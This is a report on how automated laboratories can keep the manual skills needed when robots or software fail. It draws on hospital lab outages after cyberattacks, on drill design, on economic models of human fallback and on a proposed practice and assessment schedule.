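On 28 October 2020, the University of Vermont Medical Center shut down its network after a cyberattack. Its electronic health record, which included the laboratories' information system, was down for 25 days and other systems for more than 40, according to *Anatomy of a Cyberattack* (2022), the first in a series of papers from the hospital's pathology staff. In the clinical laboratory, which tests blood and other fluids, the analysers still worked. But *The Downtime Menace* (Buchinger and Pelch, 2024), a summary for other hospital laboratories, explains that the automated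 line that fed them could no longer spin samples in a centrifuge or divide them into portions. Staff did this by hand, carried each specimen to the right instrument and typed in its details. They also had to spot dangerously abnormal results themselves, because the software that flagged them was down, and send results out by fax or runner.

Samples arrived faster than the staff could test them, but nobody knows how far output fell because the laboratory had no accurate count of the samples it processed or diverted, or of the results it reported (Goodwin, Wilburn and colleagues, 2022, *Anatomy of a Cyberattack*, second paper in the series). The hospital's anatomic pathology laboratory, which examines tissue and cells, recorded that it processed 1,362 surgical and consultation cases and 299 cell specimens, and sent another 1,308 surgical cases and 1,250 cell specimens elsewhere. It kept about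 half of the surgical work and a fifth of the cell work.

Errors increased. In another paper of the series, *Anatomy of a Cyberattack*, Frisch, Gibson and colleagues (2022) report that the laboratory amended more of its reports than before the attack, but that they observed no patient harm. Many mistakes began before a sample reached the bench. Request forms arrived with illegible handwriting, or without a collection time, patient location or unique identifier. The clinical laboratory posted "bouncers" at its door to send incomplete forms back.

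Paxton (2021) reports that the clinical laboratory regularly drilled its procedures for working without computers, but those procedures assumed an outage of about eight hours. Staff would phone through urgent results and leave everything else until the computers came back. That plan cannot last for weeks because it postpones most of the work. The tissue laboratory's plan was to stop work, according to a second article by Paxton (2021), and its staff needed about a week and a half to work out how to label and process specimens safely by hand.

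Ireland's outage was larger and lasted longer. On 14 May 2021, the Health Service Executive (HSE) switched off all its IT systems after a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt data and demand payment to unlock it. Hospitals lost their laboratory systems, patient records, email and networked phones. The official review, PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021), reports that about half of the applications were working again after a month and 99 per cent by 21 September. Recovery would probably have taken considerably longer if the attackers had not released the decryption key within a week.

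During the IT outage, more than half of Ireland's hospitals cancelled at least some outpatient appointments, but this does not measure how far laboratory output fell. Some patients received temporary record numbers, which staff later had to match to the patients' real numbers. The Health Service Executive had no plan for losing all of its IT. It had planned for emergencies such as pandemics and severe weather, which bring in more patients, and had assumed that its infrastructure would keep working.

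In London, ransomware directly hit Synnovis, a company that tests blood, urine and other specimens for hospitals and family doctors, mainly in the south-east of the city. The attack came on 3 June 2024, and full recovery took until December, according to NHS England's *Synnovis cyber incident* (2025). *Clinical and IT staff called in to increase Synnovis capability after hack* (McDonald, 2024) reports that the attack affected almost all the company's IT systems, including analytical equipment and the transmission of results, and that its laboratories went back to paper and manual protocols. The table gives figures from NHS England's *Weekly Data* (2024).

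| Week in 2024 | Pathology capacity, share of normal | Planned procedures postponed | Hospital appointments postponed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 June | 10% | 814 | 900 |
| 10–16 June | 30% | 383 | 1,301 |
| 17–23 June | 45% | 205 | 1,300 |
| 24–30 June | 54% | 136 | 1,517 |
| 1–7 July | 54% | 100 | 1,286 |
| 8–14 July | 54% | 71 | 1,028 |
| 15–21 July | 60% | 46 | 1,122 |
| 22–28 July | 67% | 52 | 1,074 |
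| 29 July–4 August | not given | 20 | 578 |
| 5–11 August | 85% | 13 | 53 |
| 12–18 August | 100% | 3 | 29 |

The total shortfall was a little over four and a half weeks of normal capacity. The percentages don't measure how fast people worked by hand, because other laboratories had taken over some of the family doctors' tests and Synnovis was restoring its computers at the same time. The last figure covers only Synnovis's own laboratories, while the earlier ones cover all pathology services in south-east London.

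The number of postponed procedures fell by five-sixths in the first four weeks, while the number of postponed appointments rose. The health service probably prioritised operations, and it reserved half of the first week's capacity for the two worst-affected hospital trusts. Hospitals may also have booked fewer operations and so had fewer to postpone.

These trusts could not cross-match blood (check a donor's blood against the patient's), so they had to use type O, according to NHS England's *Latest media statement on Synnovis cyber-attack*. One of them, King's College Hospital, later found that a long wait for a blood result was among the factors that contributed to a patient's death, as quoted in GB News' *NHS cyber attack death confirmed as patient dies after blood test delay*. An expert argues in Digital Health's *Cyber security expert calls for public inquiry into Synnovis attack* (2025)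 that there is no standard way to measure the harm cyberattacks do to patients. So the Vermont laboratory's report of no observed harm is only modestly reassuring. NHS England's weekly figures don't show whether Synnovis's staff had ever rehearsed working on paper.

### Whether staff lacked skill, people, equipment or data

Many of the problems in these laboratories had little to do with bench skills. In Vermont, the analysers kept producing results, but the printouts lacked reference ranges, which tell a doctor whether a value is normal, and sometimes lacked the patient's details. The laboratory could still reach its reference ranges because it kept them on an outside company's server, so it posted QR codes around the hospital that let doctors look them up on their phones.

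The Vermont laboratories also needed more people. Buchinger and Pelch report that staffing needs in the clinical laboratory were said to have doubled. In the tissue laboratory, staff could not write in wet gloves, so every bench needed a second person to take dictation. Cytology staff, whose own work had been sent elsewhere, filled this role. At first, some teams were overwhelmed while others sat idle. To fix this, managers set up a command team that met twice a day, according to a summary in CAP Today (2022). Synnovis's parent company brought in clinical and IT staff from its other laboratories in Britain and abroad.

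The Vermont laboratory had unexpected equipment problems. It used up its pre-printed barcode labels, and most of its printers needed the network. Some suppliers cut their connections to its instruments for fear of malware infection, so staff could not do certain routine maintenance until they had proved that the systems were safe.

The clearest lack of skill was in keeping paper records. For *A resilient workforce*, Moore, Khurshid and colleagues (2023) held focus groups with 36 Irish health workers, four of them from laboratories, four to five months after the attack. Many staff had never recorded anything on paper, so experienced colleagues had to train them. This was not skill decay, because they had never learned the skill. As those experienced colleagues retire, a hospital that has another outage may have nobody to teach it. In Vermont, the head of microbiology recalled wondering, "Do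 we remember how to do this?" That sounds more like decay, but the remark was about running a paper system, not testing samples.

Nobody reported that staff had forgotten how to use a centrifuge or divide a sample. This is weak evidence that they remembered, because the published accounts don't compare people's manual speed or accuracy with their own earlier performance. Frisch and colleagues found that diagnoses made during surgery were about as accurate as usual, but pathologists make those diagnoses themselves on ordinary days, so there was little reason to expect their skills to have decayed.

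PwC concluded that the Irish services that still used paper records were arguably the best equipped to carry on. Their staff were in practice at working on paper, and they still had their patients' records. Because these services had both advantages, it is unclear from the Irish experience how much the practice helped. A laboratory could keep its own records available with little effort by regularly printing a list of what is in each vessel and freezer.

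If a laboratory's robot breaks but its computers keep working, the problem would probably be the reverse of the one in the hospital outages. The laboratory would still have labels, records and instructions, but would mainly be short of people and manual skill. Evidence from the hospital outages therefore probably overstates the importance of paper forms for an automated research laboratory and understates that of bench practice. It is most relevant when the scheduling software fails and the robots stop as a result.

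The published accounts also cover only some of the outages that have happened. One of the Vermont pathologists told Paxton that many laboratories had suffered attacks without sharing what happened, perhaps because their institutions feared looking vulnerable. The Vermont papers come from people who ran the response, so they are well informed but not neutral. Moore and colleagues relied on volunteers and warn that their experiences may not match those in other parts of the Irish health service.

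### Switching back

On day 22 of the Vermont outage, the tissue laboratory's staff learned that their computers would be back in three days. They had just become comfortable working by hand, and the news brought a new round of stress. They had to decide what to do about billing and how to get weeks of paper reports into the electronic record.

The clinical laboratory had filled 10 or 12 filing cabinets with paper results. Its managers estimated that entering them all would take well over a year, and they decided to leave some out, partly because a typing mistake or a misread date could mislead a doctor. Staff entered the tissue reports, but they had to configure the system so that doctors would not mistake an old biopsy for a new cancer. Microbiology was still entering results in March 2021, four months after the computers came back.

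If staff move vials by hand while the software is down, the robot's database will still list the old positions. A robot that restarts from that database may pick up the wrong vial or lower a needle into a sealed one. Staff should therefore check every vial's position against the paper log before the robot moves. A drill that ends when the software comes back on would not include this check.

### Outages at research facilities

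In June 2023, attackers encrypted systems across Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin, a research centre that operates the X-ray source BESSY II. The centre shut down all its IT services, including those that supported experiments. *The macromolecular crystallography beamlines of the Helmholtz-Zentrum Berlin* describes how staff lost email and telephones and coordinated for several weeks through personal calls and in-person meetings. Keys and cards for offices and experimental areas barely worked or did not work at all. Many computers were evidence in a police investigation, so staff could not reinstall them, which delayed recovery considerably.

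An X-ray source has no obvious manual substitute, so this case offers little evidence about taking over by hand, but it does show two problems that a laboratory could easily overlook. A chemist who knows how to quench a reaction can't do it if an electronic door keeps them out of the laboratory. And a laboratory with clean backups may still have to wait for investigators before it can restart its controllers, so its plan for working by hand should not depend on a quick reinstallation.

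In 2024 and 2025, ransomware attacks disrupted two large American blood centres for 9 to 11 days each, and other suppliers filled the gap. After the first attack, 20 centres sent about 3,700 units of red cells, according to *An interorganizational task force for disasters affecting US blood supply*. This worked because one unit of blood can replace another of the same type. A biobank, which stores samples for research, could borrow freezer space from a neighbour but could not replace a lost tissue sample.

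A research laboratory can send routine analyses to another laboratory more easily than a half-finished synthesis. Cloud laboratories run experiments for customers who send instructions over the internet. If their automation failed, their staff would have the added difficulty of taking over experiments that someone else had designed, and they might not be able to contact that person.

### Designing a drill

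In a tabletop drill, staff talk through an invented failure. It costs little and quickly reveals disagreements, such as two managers who each think the other decides when to switch to manual work. A hands-on drill can reveal practical problems that talking misses, such as labels that fall off in the freezer, because staff have to do the work, preferably with harmless materials at first. A sensible order is to settle who does what in a tabletop drill and then test it in a hands-on one.

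A partial drill takes away one thing, such as the robot arm or the sample database, while everything else keeps running. It is safer than a full drill and makes the cause of a problem easier to identify, but only a full drill shows whether two stations depend on the same technician. PwC advises organisations to test their crisis plans against a scenario in which all IT and normal communications are down and recovery takes weeks or months. A laboratory must therefore have its instructions and phone numbers on paper. Vermont's tissue laboratory has since written a 37-page manual, in which it warns staff to keep the document outside the networked system.

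A laboratory cannot rehearse for 25 days, but it can set a one-day drill in the middle of an imaginary outage. The drill might begin on "day ten", with 1,000 samples waiting, no printed labels left and a third of the team at home resting. This would test how staff cope with the later days of a long outage, which Vermont's eight-hour plan did not cover.

As with competency assessments, advance notice of a drill lets the laboratory arrange cover but also lets people prepare, for instance by finding the forms the day before. An unannounced drill also shows who takes charge. A compromise is to announce the week but not the hour, and to give the safety officer the full plan. Unannounced drills should begin only when no hazardous reaction is in progress, since surprise could cause an accident.

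Every hands-on drill also needs a stopping rule written beforehand. The organisers might end the drill if a real alarm sounds, a temperature passes a set limit, or two samples can no longer be identified. One person with no other role should watch for these conditions, and anyone should be able to stop the drill with an agreed phrase that cannot be mistaken for part of the exercise. The drill should also test the decision whether to stop or continue the process itself, which is separate from the decision to end the drill.

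James Harrison, a specialist in laboratory computing, told Paxton that laboratories should practise working without computers perhaps once a year, and that many don't because it is expensive and disruptive. A yearly drill is a reasonable starting point for testing a plan, but the interval is one expert's advice and not based on measurement. The resuscitation trials suggest that staff also need individual practice more often.

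### Measuring whether drills help

The Vermont outage does not show whether drills work. The clinical laboratory had drilled and was still unready for a month of downtime, but it might have done worse without the drills. Comparing it with the tissue laboratory, which had not drilled, would be unfair because the clinical laboratory's machines kept running. When ransomware hit Scripps Health in San Diego in May 2021, its tissue laboratory used the new Vermont manual. One of the manual's authors believes it helped significantly, but this is her impression, not a measurement. *When all computers shut down*, an account of an attack on an Israeli hospital, notes that many published remedies seem intuitive compared with evidence-based medicine.

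A laboratory could measure the effect of a drill by testing staff before and after it on two similar sets of dummy samples. It could record how long staff take to start working by hand, how many samples they finish in an hour and how many they mislabel. Staff might do better on the second test only because they had practised on the first. To separate the effect of the drill from that of practice, several laboratories could run the first test together, and half of them, chosen at random, could then hold a drill before the second.

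The measurements should also distinguish improvements in skill from improvements in supplies. If staff lose an hour in the first test because nobody can find the labels, and the laboratory then buys labels, the second test will go faster even if nobody's skill has improved. Buying the labels is still useful because it saves time at little cost.

Rare errors are harder to measure. If staff mislabel 2 per cent of samples when working by hand, a drill with 50 samples has a 36 per cent chance (0.98 to the power of 50) of no mislabelled samples. The drill would need about 150 samples for a 95 per cent chance of at least one, and thousands to show that training had halved the error rate. A small laboratory would learn more from counting near misses, such as labels that a second person had to correct.

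## Deciding which manual skills a laboratory should keep

Refreshers, assessments and drills take staff away from other work, so a laboratory cannot preserve every skill its robots have replaced. Which ones it should keep depends on how often staff have to intervene and what else the laboratory could do when a machine fails.

### What people still do, and how often

The work that Ochiai and colleagues call "care" includes small decisions that are easy to overlook. If a robot can move only 100 microlitres at a time, somebody has to rewrite a 200-microlitre transfer as two. Staff refine each new robotic protocol by trial and error until it runs, and they deal with bubbles and pipetting errors once it is running.

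*Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* (Canty, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) divides staff into developers, who build the system; technicians, who monitor, repair, recalibrate and restock it; and users, who choose hypotheses and analyse data mainly through a computer. Technicians do not need the developers' depth of scientific knowledge. That is sensible in routine operation, but in an emergency the person who understands the reaction may be at home, and the technician beside the vessel may never have run it.

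Rates of human intervention are hard to find. Laboratories often call themselves "closed-loop", meaning they run without human intervention, but Canty and colleagues note that the term often leaves out restocking and maintenance.

*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) is one of the more detailed records. It describes a campaign in which an AI agent planned and supervised experiments on a flow-chemistry platform, which pumps reagents through a small reactor. The campaign lasted 5 days and 8 hours, but the platform was in use for only 34 hours. It stood idle for most of the nights and for 45 hours while people prepared hardware. A technician had to certify the vial layout on site before any chemistry could begin. The operator sent the agent 69 messages, which included changes of goal as well as help with problems. Analytical failures spoiled 3 of the 26 runs, or about 12 per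 cent, but with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 30 per cent.

A much larger campaign by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company that runs a cloud laboratory, completed 36,000 protein-making experiments in six months, according to R&D World. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* describes the human work as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading reagents and consumables. This description does not include how many times a robot needed human help to recover from a failure.

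Some developers are aiming for "dark" laboratories, which would run for long periods and handle their own faults. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) calls robust recovery in such laboratories "still immature", so for now people have to be able to step in. When deciding which skills to keep, the seriousness of failures matters as much as their number, because a laboratory could have a hundred harmless jams for every fault that can hurt someone. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024) calls for safeguards against accidents ranging from near misses to catastrophes.

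### Four responses to a failure

When a robot fails, the laboratory can stop safely and wait for a repair, switch to spare equipment, send the work to another site, or continue by hand.

| Response | What staff must be able to do | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Safe stop and wait | recognise the danger, maintain cooling and stirring, quench if necessary | the sample spoils during the wait |
| Switch to spare equipment | find the faulty device, move the samples, check the spare's calibration | the same fault disables the spare |
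| Send to another site | stabilise, label and pack samples, transfer the method, compare results | the sample cannot travel, or the method needs custom equipment |
| Continue by hand | perform every remaining step accurately and record it | the work is too fast, precise or dangerous for people |

Staff often have to stop the process safely whichever response the laboratory chooses, because they cannot move a half-finished reaction to a spare line or send it by courier until it is stable.

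Sending work elsewhere also takes preparation. Canty and colleagues point out that research groups often build hardware and software that other groups cannot easily use, and that making results reproducible across a network of sites takes a lot of effort. A laboratory that plans to rely on a partner should run the same experiment at both sites before it needs the partner's help. Canty and colleagues also describe "frugal twins", simplified, low-cost versions of automated systems that researchers use for development and testing. A frugal twin would be good for practice and might serve as a slow backup.

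A halfway option is for a person to take over by steering the robot. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had volunteers with little experience control a robot arm using a camera and a 3D mouse, a knob that moves in all directions. In one experiment, six people dealt with staged faults such as a dropped vial. Separating the controls for tilting the gripper from those for moving it raised the success rate on a half-finished transfer from 71 to 86 per cent. Each figure comes from 14 runs, so the difference is only two successes.

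In a second experiment, eight people steered the arm around obstacles to line up two markers. Fewer than half of their first two attempts succeeded, but everyone succeeded on the sixth. Steering a robot therefore seems quick to learn, at least for a simple task, and it keeps people away from hazardous material. But it is another skill that will decay without use, and it doesn't help when the arm itself has broken.

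### Why the safe stop comes first

A rough sum shows why a laboratory might preserve one manual skill and give up another:

yearly benefit of practice = failures per year × improvement in the outcome of each × value of that improvement

In this invented example, a laboratory needs an emergency quench once every two years. Practice reduces the chance of a mistake from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and a mistake costs an average of £50,000 in injury, damage and lost time. Practice therefore saves an average of £7,500 a year (0.5 × 0.3 × £50,000). The team needs a total of 24 hours of practice a year, which costs £1,440 at £60 an hour.

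Now suppose the same laboratory wants its staff to replace a robot that runs 200 experiments a day, roughly the rate of the Ginkgo campaign. Four people who are out of practice can run 80 experiments a day together, and regular practice raises that to 160. With two three-day outages a year, practice would let them run 480 more experiments a year, worth £2,400 if having each result on time is worth £5. But to stay that fast, each person needs half a day of practice a week, which costs about £46,000 a year for the team. The benefit would cover that cost only if each on-time result were worth at least about £96.

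The answer could be different for samples that spoil within hours, or for a single batch that took months to make. A laboratory with such a batch might keep two people who can finish it by hand, even if they work more slowly than the robot.

Engineers can build part of the safe stop into the equipment. *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) addresses safety boundaries and control mechanisms for AI-driven laboratories. *Autonomous 'self-driving' laboratories* recommends that the people responsible for an experiment approve its plan beforehand, including how to contain a spill and shut down safely. Good automatic protection makes staff less likely to need a manual quench, which lowers the first number in the sum. They still need the skill, because the protection can fail or be badly designed, like the automatic stop that cut off the coolant on the synthesis line.

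### Skill as a fallback for output

Two economic models from 2026 examine what an organisation would do if it weighed these costs and benefits itself. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, consider a company whose AI system is more productive than its worker but sometimes fails. Involving the worker lowers output today and builds skill for later. Expected revenue in each period is

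revenue = λR × [(1 − π)(α + δh(s − α)) + πs]

Here π is the chance that the system fails, α is its output when it works, and s is the worker's output alone, with both outputs on a scale from 0 to 1. The worker's involvement, h, also runs from 0 to 1, and δ is how strongly that involvement affects the joint output. λR is the revenue from a full workload. Because s is smaller than α, more involvement always reduces today's revenue.

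Skill changes from one period to the next according to

next skill = s + (1 − π) × [h(φπ + γ) − γ] × (α − s)

where φ is the speed of learning and γ the speed of erosion. Skill stays level when the square bracket equals zero, so the involvement needed to preserve it is

h = γ ÷ (φπ + γ)

The next table uses the values from one of the paper's illustrations, φ = 0.5 and γ = 0.3.

| Chance that the system fails | Involvement needed to preserve skill |
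|---|---|
| 45% | 57% |
| 10% | 86% |
| 1% | 98% |

As the system becomes more reliable, the worker gets less practice from its failures and so has to do more of the ordinary work to maintain their skill. But the company has less reason to provide that work. In the version with a single employer, the company involves the worker only if it expects the system's later failure rate to be high enough for the retained skill to make up for the lost output. With the illustration's values, that cut-off is about 10 per cent. A company that expected fewer failures would let the skill decay completely, and a more capable system with the same failure rate would not change its decision.

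Workers who can change jobs may prefer an employer that builds their skills. Singh and colleagues find that this can shift involvement from the least skilled workers to the most skilled, and that a more reliable system can then either raise or lower involvement. Bench work might therefore help a laboratory keep good chemists, a benefit not included in the sum above.

The model fits production work much better than emergencies. In the model, a failure only reduces the company's output and hurts nobody, and workers gain skill only through daily work, whereas a laboratory can schedule practice separately. The model therefore supports letting staff lose the ability to match a robot's throughput, but not the ability to perform a quench by hand.

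### Skill as a check on the machine

Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, model people who look for errors alongside an automated checker. Unlike the worker in the other model, these people are useful while the machine is working, because they add evidence of their own. The central equation is

d′² = baseline + human skill + checker

where d′ is a measure of how well someone can tell faulty cases from sound ones (it is not the effect size d). The baseline is what people without special training could detect.

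In the paper's middle example, the baseline is 0.25, human skill is 2.46 and the checker contributes 6.25. If the organisation accepts false alarms on 5 per cent of sound cases, it detects 91 per cent of errors with the checker and 50 per cent without it. One more unit of skill would raise detection from 50 to 61 per cent without the checker, but only from 91 to 93 per cent with it. The better the checker, the less an extra unit of skill adds while the checker is working, so an organisation that minimises its expected costs funds less practice.

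| Automated checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors detected while it works | Detected when it first fails | Detected ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

These figures come from a simulation with assumed values. The simulated organisation foresees the loss of skill and bears the full consequences of every error. It knowingly accepts poor performance at the start of a rare outage in exchange for fewer errors overall.

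The table shows the effect of a more accurate checker when the frequency of failures is held constant. If failures also become rarer, an organisation that minimises expected cost gives them less weight and has even less reason to practise. A fixed standard, such as detecting half of all errors whenever the checker fails, does not weaken as failures become rarer. In the simulation, meeting that standard adds nothing to costs with the two weaker checkers and about 15 per cent with the strongest.

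Gan and Gan also calculate how much skill an organisation must hold in reserve if new training takes time to work. If a share q of the skill survives each period, and training started when the checker fails first helps L periods later, then

skill needed at the start = minimum skill ÷ q^(L − 1)

If staff lose 10 per cent of their skill per period and the delay is four periods, they must start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or 1.37, times the minimum. But an organisation may need no reserve if it can safely delay the decision, suspend the work or use a second source of evidence. A dependable safe stop gives a laboratory this delay, so it can hold little or no reserve of manual skill for any task that can wait until somebody has relearned it.

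Both papers cite the Polish colonoscopy study as evidence that AI erodes skill, although two larger studies suggest otherwise. Both models can show that a well-run organisation may have good financial reasons to lose its fallback, but because their values are illustrative, they cannot show how much practice a particular laboratory should fund.

### The case for letting manual skill go

A spare machine may be a better investment than a practised chemist. If a synthesis line is out of action 2 per cent of the time, the laboratory loses about 175 hours a year. If it had a second line that was equally reliable and failed independently of the first, both would be out of action 0.04 per cent of the time (0.02 × 0.02), or about three and a half hours a year. The spare needs maintenance, but it can run overnight and while staff are on leave.

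Working by hand also brings people closer to toxic or reactive material, and tired people make mistakes that a robot would not. Some automated tasks have no practical manual version. For example, nobody can push a syringe by hand steadily enough to replace a flow reactor's pumps for an hour. Canty and colleagues expect the next generation of laboratory robots to use procedures designed around the machines' precision instead of copying what people do, so more and more tasks will have no earlier manual skill to preserve.

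This case is convincing for most production work, but weaker where one fault can disable both lines. Suppose that one in ten of the first line's failures also stops the spare, because the two share a power supply, a network, a batch of reagent or a faulty software update. The time with neither line working would then rise from three and a half hours a year to about 20. The hospital laboratories had this problem when they lost the information systems their instruments shared.

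A laboratory can also lose a system permanently. Frimpong (2026) argues in *AI Debris* that organisations often withdraw AI systems, for instance because a supplier leaves the market or a regulator intervenes. He adds that removing a system does not bring back the human skill it displaced. The argument is mainly conceptual, and its two cases are a recruitment tool and a welfare-fraud algorithm, so it only weakly supports keeping bench skills. In any case, a laboratory with months of warning could retrain its staff.

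The risk of a failure that stops both lines is a good reason for staff to be able to make everything safe without the robots, but it does little to justify keeping them able to run production by hand. A power cut, for example, may also stop the fume extraction, and then the right response is to stabilise what people can reach safely and leave.

A spare machine also doesn't protect against a wrong result that looks normal. Möller and colleagues ran a second campaign on a platform that mixes liquids and photographs droplets to measure how far they spread. The control script recorded every failed measurement as 180 degrees, far from the 65 degrees they wanted. Two measurements failed on mixtures close to the best found so far, so the optimising software treated that promising region as very poor. The experimentalist traced the failures to a backlight that had shifted slightly. An identical second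 platform running the same script would have misrecorded its failures the same way.

The AI agent was of some use here. Without being told about the backlight, it later recognised that a failed measurement should count as missing and proposed a corrected campaign. In the flow-chemistry work, the operator asked the agent to investigate a yield of exactly zero, and it confirmed from the raw spectrum that there was no detectable product. But Möller and colleagues also cite a catalysis study from July 2026 in which a language model made silent reasoning errors that only human inspection caught.

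Judging a result takes different skills from producing it quickly. The experimentalist who found the shifted backlight had to understand how the camera detects the edge of a droplet, but did not have to dispense hundreds of droplets a day. Some hands-on work probably helps, because a person who can still make the measurement with a separate manual instrument can independently check an automated result that looks odd. Nobody has measured how much bench practice this judgement needs.

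The chemist's laboratory could therefore keep a short list of manual skills:

- holding a reaction steady and quenching it, for everyone who may be alone with the line;
- taking a reference measurement by hand and recognising a faulty one, for the people who approve results;
- finishing a batch by hand, for two people, if the laboratory makes batches it cannot replace.

It can stop practising for speed, and it can drop manual versions of tasks that are safe to leave until the robot is repaired.

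### Whether an AI assistant could coach unpractised staff

Even this list might be too long if an AI assistant could talk an unpractised chemist through a quench. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested a related idea in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, and found that help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks.

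The trial used models from mid-2025, and current ones are much more capable. It also tested novices, not experts whose skills had lapsed. A chemist who added reagents by hand for years already knows how to handle the glassware and may need only a reminder of the next step. An AI assistant can give that reminder more easily than it can teach how a pipette should feel. The result therefore counts against relying on AI to replace initial training, but it is much less informative about using AI to prompt someone who was once good at the task.

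In more recent work with stronger models, Möller and colleagues tested an agent that could analyse a spectrum and repair a faulty campaign, so an assistant may now be useful for diagnosis. The agent did not guide anyone through manual work, and it could not detect that the backlight had moved. An assistant that guides bench work would need a camera on the vessel and a temperature reading from it, or the chemist would have to stop and describe what was happening.

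Guidance can also hurt performance at first. After the volunteers steering the robot arm had made six attempts, Wu and colleagues showed them recommended paths to copy. Success dropped on the next attempt, then recovered. The volunteers eventually took about half as long as in their unguided runs, though by then they had also had more practice. There were only eight volunteers and the guidance came from people, so this is only weak evidence about AI guidance. An initial drop would matter to a chemist taking over a warming vessel, who may not get a second attempt.

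To test this directly, researchers would recruit chemists who had not done a manual addition for a year and call them to a mock failure with harmless liquids. Half, chosen at random, would have a printed checklist, and the others would have the same checklist and an AI assistant. The researchers would score each chemist's first attempt on omitted steps and time. Both groups would have the checklist because it is cheap and already helps people remember steps, so the assistant is worth having only if it improves on the checklist.

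Regardless of the trial's result, an assistant that runs on the laboratory's network could fail in the same outage as the robots, but staff could still use the printed checklist on the wall.

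## A practice and assessment schedule for an automated laboratory

This section proposes a schedule for an invented laboratory to show how evidence from other fields might be put into practice. No laboratory has tried the schedule, and many of its numbers are judgements.

The laboratory has a robotic synthesis line with a two-litre cooled vessel, a liquid-handling robot that prepares dilutions, and an analyser that measures how much product a sample contains. For manual work it has a spare vessel with a hand-operated valve, pipettes, measuring flasks and a balance. Twelve people run the laboratory, two to a shift. Each works 220 eight-hour shifts a year, for a total of 2,640. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 2 × 3 × 365 = 2,190 of them. That leaves 450 shifts, or 3,600 hours, to cover sickness, maintenance and training.

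### Three tasks and their minimum levels

All twelve people practise the safe stop, since any of them could be beside the vessel when the line fails. The six who approve results also practise preparing a dilution series by hand and diagnosing a suspect reading. Nobody practises running production by hand, because that work can wait until the robots are running again.

The minimum standard for the safe stop is to bring the vessel under control within six minutes of the alarm without missing a critical step. The critical steps are closing the reagent valve, restoring the coolant, looking for a settled layer before restarting the stirrer, and checking the vent before adding any quench. Without cooling, the vessel in this example would reach its temperature limit in 12 minutes, so the six-minute standard leaves half that time in reserve. A real laboratory would have to work out these times for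 each reaction. A reaction that could reach its limit in two minutes would need automatic protection, because even a well-practised person might not act in time.

The dilution series consists of four tenfold dilutions, each made from the one before. All four must be within 5 per cent of the correct concentration, with no labelling mistakes, in 45 minutes. A consistent error compounds, so it shows most clearly in the last flask. If someone transfers 2 per cent too much each time, the last dilution will be 8 per cent too strong (1.02 to the power of 4 is 1.08).

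The time limit should be based on how long competent people take to do the task by hand, because the robot's time is a poor guide. When a hospital laboratory lost its computers in a cyberattack, labelling and checking blood by hand took around 30 minutes instead of under 20, according to *Laboratory Errors* (2025) from SHOT, the British scheme that collects reports of blood transfusion errors.

For the suspect reading, a person has 30 minutes with the raw data to decide whether a result is faulty and name the next thing to check. The minimum is ten correct decisions out of twelve over a year.

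### Calculating the first practice interval

Suppose the laboratory wants people to keep 70 per cent of what they gained in training. They can then lose 30 per cent. With Tatel's average gain in accuracy of 1.49 standard deviations and the accuracy equation, the calculation is:

0.30 × 1.49 = 0.447

0.25 + 0.08 × months = 0.447

months = (0.447 − 0.25) / 0.08 = 2.5

For speed, the average gain is 1.89 and the predicted loss is 0.14 plus 0.06 a month:

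0.30 × 1.89 = 0.567

months = (0.567 − 0.14) / 0.06 = 7.1

The answer depends heavily on the target, so the next table repeats the calculation for two other targets. It also covers scores that combine speed and accuracy, for which the gain is 2.47 and the loss is 0.58 plus 0.06 a month.

| Share of the gain to keep | Accuracy | Speed | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4.3 months | 10.3 months | 6.8 months |
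| 70% | 2.5 months | 7.1 months | 2.7 months |
| 80% | 0.6 months | 4.0 months | none |

"None" means that no interval is short enough to keep 80 per cent of the gain. The mixed equation starts with a loss of 0.58, which is already 23 per cent of the gain, so it implies that even daily practice would not be enough. This is obviously wrong, and results from fitting a straight line to losses that probably start steeply. The method is therefore least reliable at the short intervals that matter most for dangerous tasks.

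The 2.5-month and seven-month figures are averages over very different tasks, so neither guarantees safety. Given the spread between studies, about one in six would have a true accuracy loss of at least 1.1 standard deviations after 2.5 months, leaving a quarter or less of the average gain.

Keeping 70 per cent of the gain is also different from having a 70 per cent chance of success. If the lowest acceptable score is one standard deviation below the newly trained average, about 84 per cent of people reach it at the end of training. After 2.5 months, with the same spread of scores, about 71 per cent would, so nearly three people in ten would fall short on a quench.

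A task with a time limit needs both speed and accuracy, so the shorter interval applies. The longer interval for speed does not justify waiting seven months, because a chemist who quickly opens the wrong valve has failed the task.

The laboratory therefore starts with these intervals:

- **Safe stop: one month.** A mistake could injure someone, and monthly practice did best in the resuscitation trials. The accuracy equation predicts that people keep 78 per cent of their gain at one month, though it is weak over so short a gap.
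- **Dilution series: two months.** This is the 2.5 months from the equation, with a small margin. A mistake usually costs only a repeat.
- **Suspect reading: two months.** This interval is a guess. Tatel's data contain no purely mental tasks, and the earlier evidence suggests that mental skills fade faster than physical ones.

### How each check works

Staff are assessed on their first attempt at each session, without rehearsal, and then have coached practice. The table gives the details, including the faults that the assessor hides. The time limits, pass marks and consequences are choices, since the experiments used to set the intervals did not test them.

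| | Safe stop | Dilution series | Suspect reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessor observes | every step, from the alarm to a stable temperature | technique in two sessions a year, results in all six | the reasoning, aloud, and the decision |
| Hidden fault | in one session in three, a circulator that stops without an alarm | once a year, a pipette that delivers 3% too little | half the cases faulty, half sound |
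| Time limit | 6 minutes | 45 minutes | 30 minutes a case |
| Pass mark | all critical steps | all four flasks within 5%, no wrong labels | 10 of 12 cases a year |
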